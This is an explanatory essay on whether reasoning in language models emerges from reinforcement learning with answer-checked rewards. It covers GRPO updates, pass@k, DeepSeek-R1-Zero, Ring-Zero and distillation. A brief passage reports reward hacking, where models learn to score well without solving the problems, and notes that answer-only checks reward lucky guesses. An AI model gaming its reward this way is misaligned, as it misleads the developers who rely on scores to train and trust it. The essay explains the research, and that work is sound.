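# Can reasoning emerge from reinforcement learning without human teaching?

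## How a language model is trained to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Such models score far higher than their predecessors on mathematics, programming and logic. Much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

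This training doesn't require anyone to show the model a good solution, because a grader only has to recognise a correct final answer. Some researchers conclude that the models work out how to reason for themselves. Others hold that the reward merely brings out what the models had already absorbed from human writing, and a third group wants to train models without any human text. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training does to a model and what the model could do beforehand.

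### Predicting text

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. For any run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

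Pretraining sets those probabilities. Developers start with a network of random numbers and adjust them, over trillions of tokens of mostly human text, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the methods that follow pretraining, that this objective gives every token the same weight regardless of quality. The tokens in a flawed proof therefore count as much as those in a correct one.

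The result is a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A base model continues text in the style of its training data, so it may not do what a user wants. Given an exam question, it may write a solution or five more exam questions.

### Chain of thought

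The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example question in its prompt came with only an answer. When the example also showed the arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With eight hand-written worked examples in its prompt and no further training, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM achieved the best result then published on a standard set of school word problems.

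In tests on LaMDA, another Google model, the content of the written steps mattered, and the steps had to come before the answer. To check whether the steps helped only because more tokens mean more computation, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead, and it scored about the same as it did without any steps. They also put the reasoning after the answer, to check whether the examples only helped the model recall knowledge it already had, and the score was again about the same as with no reasoning. Small models did not benefit from the technique and wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning.

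### Imitating worked solutions

Prompting does not change the model itself. To make a model work step by step by default, developers can train it further on worked examples written by people or by another model, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early dataset for this, GSM8K, built at OpenAI. It contains 8,500 school math problems, 7,500 of them for training, and each takes between two and eight steps to solve. Contractors wrote the problems and solutions in ordinary language. Other contractors then solved each problem from scratch, and it entered the dataset only if the answers agreed.

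*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical problem, which asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution divides 48 by 2 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72.

Fine-tuning on such items uses the same objective as pretraining, but on different text. The model learns to give a high probability to "24" where the contractor wrote "24". Most of the benefit comes from the worked steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

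They extrapolated from their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, and estimated that imitation would need a model with 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many, to reach 80% on GSM8K. This was too pessimistic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports 82.9% for a fine-tuned model with only 7 billion parameters, which had first been pretrained on a large amount of mathematical text. Even a small model can do well by imitation if the text is good enough.

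Imitation requires good worked solutions, which are expensive to produce. DeepSeek argues that these solutions also teach the wrong thing, because people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts when they write up a solution. The Natalia solution, for example, is two lines of arithmetic with no false start and no check. DeepSeek also argues that training on such text ties the model to human ways of solving problems and keeps it from finding any better ones. Unlike reward, though, imitation can teach a model from a problem it never solves itself.

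### Rewarding correct answers

The alternative keeps the question and the final answer but drops the worked solution. The model writes its own solution, and a program checks whether its final answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly used scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. A verifiable reward replaces that network with a fixed check.

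DeepSeek's check depends on the subject. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to mark them. It also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen that long training leads to reward hacking, where the model finds ways to score well without solving the problems.

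Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and a program that checks only the answer accepts these too. How often this happens depends on the task. Wei and colleagues read LaMDA's reasoning on 50 word problems it had answered correctly and found it sound in 48. The risk is higher with multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. DeepSeek trained on 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

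### One update, step by step

A reinforcement learning algorithm turns those zeros and ones into changes in the model. The most common choice for reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the field's "workhorse". *DeepSeekMath* applied it to a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, using scores from a reward model. *Tulu 3* also started from a fine-tuned model, but used automatic checks and a different algorithm. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's experimental counterpart, combined GRPO with automatic checks and started directly from the base model, a set-up researchers call zero RL.

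An update starts with a question, which DeepSeek placed in a short template. The template has instructions to write a reasoning process and then an answer, each between its own markers, but no hint about how to reason. The current model then writes 16 answers, which differ because it samples each token at random. The checker marks each answer. Suppose 4 are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 are wrong and get 0.

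Next comes a comparison within the group. For answer *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The mean reward here is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The four positive values and twelve negative values sum to zero, apart from rounding.

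DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers. If all 16 answers do this, the bonus has no effect, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the spread.

Finally, the training adjusts the parameters so that every token in a right answer becomes a little more probable in its context, with a push proportional to 1.73, and every token in a wrong answer a little less probable, with a push proportional to 0.58. As Wang and colleagues stress, all tokens of an answer share one advantage, so if a correct answer contains a two-page dead end, the dead end gets +1.73 as well. The calculation does not separate good steps from bad ones. That happens only through repetition over many questions, as habits that turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones become more probable on balance.

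Wang and colleagues describe imitation and reward with one formula, in which training multiplies the gradient that makes each token more likely by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens come from a person or another model and the coefficient is always 1. In an intermediate method, the model writes the solutions and is trained to imitate only the correct ones, so the coefficient is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. GRPO makes the coefficient negative for wrong answers, so the model also learns from its failures.

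The group mean indicates how hard the question was. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, estimates this with a second network, about as large as the model itself, that predicts the eventual reward from a half-written answer. The second network takes a lot of memory, and DeepSeek found the prediction especially hard for long chains of thought, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids these problems by averaging the rewards of 16 finished answers.

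Two mechanisms keep the changes small. Clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. The other mechanism is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek made this penalty weak for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Many other developers drop the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*. As a result, little in the algorithm keeps the model close to its starting point over a long run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, producing about 5.3 million answers in total.

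### When a group teaches nothing

The advantage depends heavily on how many of the 16 answers are right.

| Right answers of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
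| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean. The top of the fraction and the standard deviation are then both zero, so the formula strictly gives zero divided by zero. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the bottom, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which makes the advantage zero. The rewards then make no token more or less likely. The developers of two open models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, discard such groups.

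*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. This may help on a hard question, where the one correct answer in 16 is strongly reinforced, but on an easy question a single wrong answer is discouraged just as strongly. The OLMo 3 team left out the division for this reason, and Magistral's developers instead divide by the standard deviation across a whole batch of questions.

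Groups in which every answer is wrong matter most to whether reasoning can emerge without human teaching, because a reward can only strengthen something the model has already written. If the base model never reaches the answer to a problem, it learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, however long training runs. Wang and colleagues describe a hybrid method that addresses this by switching, with some models, to a worked solution whenever a whole group fails. Reward alone can still help indirectly, since practice on problems the model sometimes solves may change it enough that it occasionally solves one it never could before.

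### One attempt or many

Researchers therefore want to know how often a model succeeds in one attempt, and also whether it ever succeeds. The measure pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. For one problem that the model solves with probability *p* per attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

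$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 50 of 200 attempts right. Its pass@1 is about 0.25 and its pass@10 about 0.94.

The same formula applies to a GRPO group of 16 answers, where pass@16 is the chance that at least one is right. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 15% of its groups contain a success and the other 85% are wasted. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% contain one.

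Nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. The standard remedy is to draw *n* answers, more than *k*, count the *c* that pass, and work out what share of all possible sets of *k* would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

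On a benchmark with many problems, researchers compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first would hide how a model's successes are spread across problems. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, one model might solve each problem a quarter of the time, while another solves one problem half the time and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 0.25, but the first model has a pass@10 of 0.94 and the second only 0.50.

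The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model by imitation on GSM8K, making 100 passes over the data. The share of problems it solved with one guess kept rising, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply. They attributed the drop to overconfidence, which made the model's answers too alike. Researchers disagree about whether training a base model with rewards has the same effect.

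### What "emerge" can mean

Claims that reasoning "emerges" often conflate several meanings of the word. Wei and colleagues used it to describe an effect of model size, since their prompting technique helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. That meaning doesn't involve reward. In the debate over reinforcement learning, the word has three other meanings.

"Without human teaching" can mean that nobody demonstrated the behaviour in fine-tuning. This is the easiest claim to check, because it only requires looking at how the model was trained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero meets this definition, since DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and used a prompt template that did not prescribe a reasoning method.

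Emergence can mean that the ability was absent from the base model. The training recipe can't show this, so someone has to test the base model, preferably with many attempts per problem. If a base model checks its own work in one answer out of a hundred, and in sixty after training, self-checking emerged in the sense that nobody demonstrated it, but the ability was already there. Researchers speak of elicitation when training makes an existing ability reliable, and of discovery when the model gains one it did not have in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests both. Its introduction expresses hope for "novel reasoning capabilities", while its conclusion credits pretrained models with "substantial potential" that training unlocks.

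It can also mean that the behaviour was absent from human text. This is separate from whether the base model can produce it. A way of reasoning may appear in a few thousand documents and still be too rare for the base model to produce, and a base model may combine things that no single document combines. This sense is also by far the hardest to establish, because someone would have to search trillions of tokens for something that may have no fixed wording. In R1-Zero's case, the behaviour was probably present in the text. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and with it a significant amount of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so not all of the text was written by humans.

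## The case that reasoning emerges from reward alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked solutions because it suspected that they hold a model back. Their cost limits how many problems a developer can train on, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that they also confine a model to human methods. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model may use any method that works, including methods that no person would have written down.

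On this view, a developer needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, but not large-scale annotation. DeepSeek expects machines trained this way to surpass people at tasks that a program can mark, however difficult people find them. It accepts that the method is limited for tasks without a dependable automatic check, such as good writing. For those tasks, DeepSeek still relied on human-annotated examples when it built R1, and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

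Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general version of this argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years encoding how people understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, through search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

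Sutton thinks researchers build in human knowledge because most projects assume a fixed supply of computing, even though computing keeps getting cheaper. When the supply is fixed, human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Building it in helps at first and is satisfying, but it later complicates the system and interferes with search and learning, the two methods he thinks can keep improving as computation grows. On this view, worked solutions are a language model's built-in knowledge, and trial and error is the general method that should eventually work better.

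R1-Zero is an awkward example of this lesson. Sutton wanted agents that can "discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a base model pretrained on trillions of tokens of human text contains many of those discoveries. DeepSeek removed human methods only from the last stage of training. Its experiment can therefore show whether a model pretrained on human text still needs human demonstrations of reasoning, which is a narrower question than whether it needs human knowledge.

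### What R1-Zero achieved

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a reward that weighted correct answers and correct formatting equally. The mathematics questions ranged in difficulty from regional contests to international Olympiads. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit.

The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reinforcement learning therefore added 3% to 4% to that cost.

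DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students with 30 problems that have numerical answers. To get a stable figure for accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1), DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem 64 times and averaged the results. Accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7% by majority vote, in which the model answers a problem many times and only its most common answer counts. DeepSeek lists 16 answers per vote in its training chart but mentions 64 in its notes on the test.

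The gains came mostly on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The model's accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

A high score on a published exam may partly reflect memory. The base model's training data runs to July 2024, after AIME 2024 took place. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. It concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO) took place after the cut-off, so memory of the exam can't explain R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on it.

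The table compares R1-Zero with two other models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary chat model trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, but not for long reasoning. R1 is the version DeepSeek built for the public, trained with human-edited examples as well as rewards.

| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
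| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The table shows that a model can become very good at contest mathematics without being shown worked solutions in fine-tuning. R1-Zero also beats R1 on the Olympiad and on graduate-level science, as one would expect if human examples constrain a model. But R1 is well ahead on programming, and its extra training also had to make it readable, helpful and harmless, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. R1-Zero's large lead over DeepSeek-V3 doesn't prove that reward is better than imitation either, since V3's demonstrations didn't teach it to reason at length.

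The improvement was also narrow, and the reward did not discourage other problems. R1-Zero got worse at following instructions during training, falling from the base model's score of 58.6%. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and DeepSeek describes its reasoning as hard to read.

### The "aha moment"

Accuracy scores reveal little about how a model reaches its answers. DeepSeek bases its claim that R1-Zero developed its own reasoning strategies on what the model wrote before giving its answers. The best-known example comes from a checkpoint partway through training. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where *a* is greater than 1. The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root, squared again and got a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and said it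 would go through the problem again step by step.

The model next squared the original equation exactly as before, and the passage DeepSeek printed ends before any answer. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to rethink, but the passage only shows the model starting over, not catching a mistake or finding a better approach.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* has more systematic evidence. Three people each listed words that signal reflection, then merged their lists into a single list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". DeepSeek counted these words in the model's answers throughout training and found that they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek also calls this spike an "aha moment", and infers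 that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

These counts have some problems. The answers grew much longer during training, and a model that wrote six times as much in the same way would use each of these words six times as often. DeepSeek mentions no adjustment for length. "But" and "however" also have many uses in a solution that are unrelated to reflection. The timing of "wait" is suspicious too, because its use spikes at about the point where DeepSeek doubled the length limit, at step 8,200. DeepSeek says that this change caused a jump in accuracy and response length, but doesn't connect it to the new vocabulary. The larger limit can't be the whole explanation, since the word had begun to appear thousands of steps earlier.

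Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, objects in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the reward also reinforces dead ends. He calls it strange to conclude from such training that the model "learned something about the process". He doubts that the text corresponds to the steps by which the model solves a problem, even where producing it clearly helps. The word counts can't settle this. A better test would measure how often the model corrected a wrong answer after writing "wait", and how much accuracy it lost if someone cut such passages.

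*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in September 2025, and *Scientific American* reports that DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model at the referees' request. The published version still includes the "aha moment," which I think supports a modest claim.

Words associated with checking became five to seven times more common, although nobody had demonstrated them in fine-tuning. The model must have used some of these words from the start, since a frequency of zero cannot increase fivefold.

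### Ring-Zero

R1-Zero is one model, and most attempts to repeat the experiment have used much smaller ones. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used a larger one. The team, from Renmin University of China, the Chinese company Ant Group and two other universities, applied zero RL to a base model with one trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are active for any given token. For comparison, they also trained a model from the same family with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active.

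The first stage resembles R1-Zero's training, with groups of 16 answers, rewards for accuracy and format, and a weak penalty for drifting from a reference copy. The main change is that Tang and colleagues keep every token in the update and only cap its weight. They reason that a base model gives the language of step-by-step derivation a very low probability, so ordinary clipping would discard some of the tokens that matter most. In tests on the smaller model, the share of groups with only failed answers dropped much faster with this variant than with plain GRPO, but the variant was also the most prone to collapse. The length limit started at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached about 64,000.

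The next stage was self-distillation. The team had the trained model solve each problem several times, kept the shortest correct solution, and asked the model to cut anything redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these trimmed solutions. A second stage of reinforcement learning used a formula that no longer favours long answers and dropped the drift penalty. The third stage taught the model three levels of effort, which a user selects through the prompt.

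On AIME 2026, pass@1 was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after self-distillation and 92.5% after the second stage. It fell to 91.4% after the third, at the highest level of effort. The eight leading models the team lists for comparison scored between 89.8% and 98.3%, and the trillion-parameter model beat only one of them. Only the 84.2% score comes from zero RL in the strict sense, because the later scores build on supervised fine-tuning, even if the model wrote the examples itself.

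| Test (pass@1 in %) | 1 trillion, first stage | 104 billion, first stage | 104 billion, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.1 | 71.2 | 86.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 63.5 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 84.2 | 65.3 | 78.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 76.7 | 55.2 | 70.3 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 75.8 | 54.8 | 68.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 66.2 | 50.3 | 62.6 |

HMMT is another mathematics competition for high school students. After the first stage, the larger model scores higher on every test. It also learned faster, reaching its AIME scores after 3,600 steps, compared with 5,200 for the smaller model. Tang and colleagues also claim that its lead widens significantly on harder tests, but their figures don't show this in percentage points. The lead varies between 16 and 22 points and is smallest on HMMT February 2026, where both models score lowest.

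The team calls its results a validation of the bitter lesson. Its best argument is that the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own work, while the larger model did both without one. If that holds up, scale replaced a piece of human design. But this compares only two models, and the difference could have causes other than size.

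The project still relied on human design. In a test on the smaller model, the reward eventually crashed when the team removed the drift penalty from the first stage. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model also compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, and training collapsed within about 800 steps without a correction for this. Neither fix contains information about how to solve a mathematics problem, so both are compatible with Sutton's argument, but trial and error at this size only worked after people had done a good deal of engineering.

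### Discovery, then sharpening

Tang and colleagues argue that reward training first extends what a model can solve and then makes it more reliable. They tracked two measures during early training: pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts is right, and pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret the rise as a discovery phase, in which the model finds new reasoning patterns, and the plateau as the start of a sharpening phase, in which it learns to use those patterns consistently. They say this result "proves" the shift from discovery to sharpening.

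The evidence is a single chart. The discussion of it doesn't name the benchmark or the model, or give values for either curve. Without those values, it is unclear why pass@1024 levelled off. If it did so at 70%, the model had probably stopped gaining access to new problems, but if it reached 98%, the test had run out of problems for it to solve, and discovery might have continued on a harder one.

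The early rise is also ambiguous. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts. By the formula in the previous section, its pass@1024 is about 40%. If training raises the success rate to one in 200, pass@1024 rises to 99%. On the chart this would look like a new problem solved, although the base model could already solve it and training only made success ten times as likely. Part of the rise could also come from learning simpler things, such as stopping after the answer and putting it in the place the checker reads.

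The chart is consistent with two phases but is far from proving them. A stronger test would find problems that the base model fails in many thousands of attempts, then check whether the trained model solves them, preferably on several benchmarks and with more than one training run.

The team also claims less than the word "discovery" suggests, though its paper is one of the most ambitious demonstrations of reasoning without human examples. The team describes the new patterns as dormant after pretraining and says that training unlocks latent capabilities. It also calls the knowledge from pretraining on human text a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning can't transcend, and says that if a proof technique is missing from the pretraining data, rewards won't produce it.

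### Small models and distillation

Outside replication matters because DeepSeek didn't release its training data. Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have made the emergence of reasoning much less impressive. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggest the training method is good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

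Several of these attempts are open projects on small models. Tang and colleagues credit two from 2025, SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero, with working out which training settings keep zero RL stable. Given such projects, R1-Zero can be explained without assuming a hidden supply of OpenAI's reasoning. The projects can't rule out that AI-written text in pretraining contributed, since base models generally learn from the web.

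Zero RL can work on a small model, but it is often a poor way to make one good. DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, one by reinforcement learning with much the same settings as R1-Zero and the other by distillation, and the distilled copy performed better. It was trained on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning solutions that an intermediate version of R1 had written and that had passed a check.

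Ring-Zero has a similar result, shown in the last column of the table above. Distillation gave the 104-billion-parameter model 78.0% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% from its own reinforcement learning, and the advantage was 12 to 15 points on every test. Tang and colleagues don't give the teacher's size, describing it only as "the trained first-stage RL expert". It was probably the trillion-parameter model, because that model gained about 4 points on AIME 2026 when it learned from its own trimmed solutions, and it would be surprising if the smaller one had gained 13 in the same way. If the smaller model did learn from its own solutions, the benefit came from cleaning them up and not from a stronger teacher.

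The team also fine-tuned two outside models on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's solutions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.4%, against 72.6% for the version trained on R1's 800,000 examples, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 74.5%, against 70.0%. The team attributes the higher scores to the clear structure of Ring-Zero's solutions. But Ring-Zero is also better at mathematics than R1, so its solutions may be better for reasons other than structure.

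Distillation has an advantage on hard problems, because a small model can learn from a teacher's solution even when all 16 of its own attempts fail. Very large models can also learn quickly this way. DeepSeek began work on R1 by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten in a more natural style. That alone raised the model's score on AIME 2024 to 59.0%, which gave it about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero had made over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

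A disappointing result from zero RL on a small model is therefore weak evidence of what the method can do on a large one. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek needed a decent guesser to start with. A larger base model guesses better, so it receives useful rewards on more of the hard problems. Tang and colleagues cite another project, AceReason-Nemotron, as showing that reinforcement learning can outperform distillation once the model has enough capacity. Nobody has yet established how much capacity is enough, and results from two models in one family can't settle it.

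Distillation also needs a teacher model. R1 learned from R1-Zero's solutions, and the small models learned from R1's, but R1-Zero had no solutions from a stronger model to imitate. Its reasoning came either from trial and error or from what the base model had already learned.

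## The case that reward brings out what pretraining already taught

On the elicitation view, R1-Zero's reasoning came from the text used to pretrain its base model, and the reward only taught the model to reason by default.

The strongest argument for this view is that GRPO's first updates can strengthen only what the base model already writes. The reward also carries little information. A right-or-wrong mark provides at most one bit, so the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's run yielded at most about two-thirds of a megabyte about which solutions work. That seems far too little to teach mathematics, but it may be enough to teach a model which of its existing habits to rely on. The argument from information isn't conclusive, since programs that learn Go from self-play become very strong with little more than a win or a loss per game.

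*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sorted the solutions of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one of them trained with reward, into reasoning patterns. The reward-trained model used the most successful patterns more often, but in algebra, for example, each pattern succeeded about as often in both models. A model can apparently improve by choosing better among its methods, without getting better at any of them. The comparison is imperfect because the other model was Qwen's chat version, not the base model that the reward-trained one started from.

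If the elicitation view is right, a reasoning model's habits should be visible before it receives any reward. Much of the improvement should also be possible with a poor reward, or with no further training.

### Habits that came before the reward

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts per problem. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

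The team looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen's base model showed all four much more often than Llama's. Qwen's scores rose sharply around step 30 of training, as checking and backtracking became more common, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also taught Llama the habits directly, by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama's score stayed at 30% to 35% when the examples contained an empty chain of thought or a string of placeholder tokens, so the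 benefit didn't come from writing more. When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

Gandhi and colleagues then tested the role of pretraining more directly. They searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent. They selected documents rich in the four habits and, as a control, documents with almost none. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same question-thought-answer format, and the team continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on habit-rich text performed about as well as the smaller Qwen model, while the one trained on the control text improved little.

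This is good causal evidence that a small amount of text can decide how much a small model gains from reward. It doesn't show that reward can never develop a missing habit. The runs were short, and a habit that appears once in 10,000 answers would hardly ever appear in them, but it would appear hundreds of times in a run as long as R1-Zero's. The way Qwen worked also changed. Early on, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without commenting.

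R1-Zero is a harder case because few people can run a model of its size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 problems from the MATH training set with R1-Zero's prompt template. The base model already reflected on its work fairly often. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The team counted an answer as reflective only if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "recheck" or "think again", and a second model also judged it reflective. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives.

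This behaviour therefore predates DeepSeek's "aha moment". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) makes a similar case for the word "wait", tracing it through versions of one base model to find where in the model's earlier training it entered. It also points out that the claim of emergent self-checking in Ring-Zero was made without reporting how often the base model checked itself.

R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, so Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection could explain its higher scores. They drew 100 R1-Zero answers to each of a set of questions and compared those that contained reflection with those that did not. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. The team acknowledges that reflection may still have helped R1-Zero explore during training. But if reflection isn't what makes the answers correct, finding it in the base model does little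 to explain where the higher accuracy came from.

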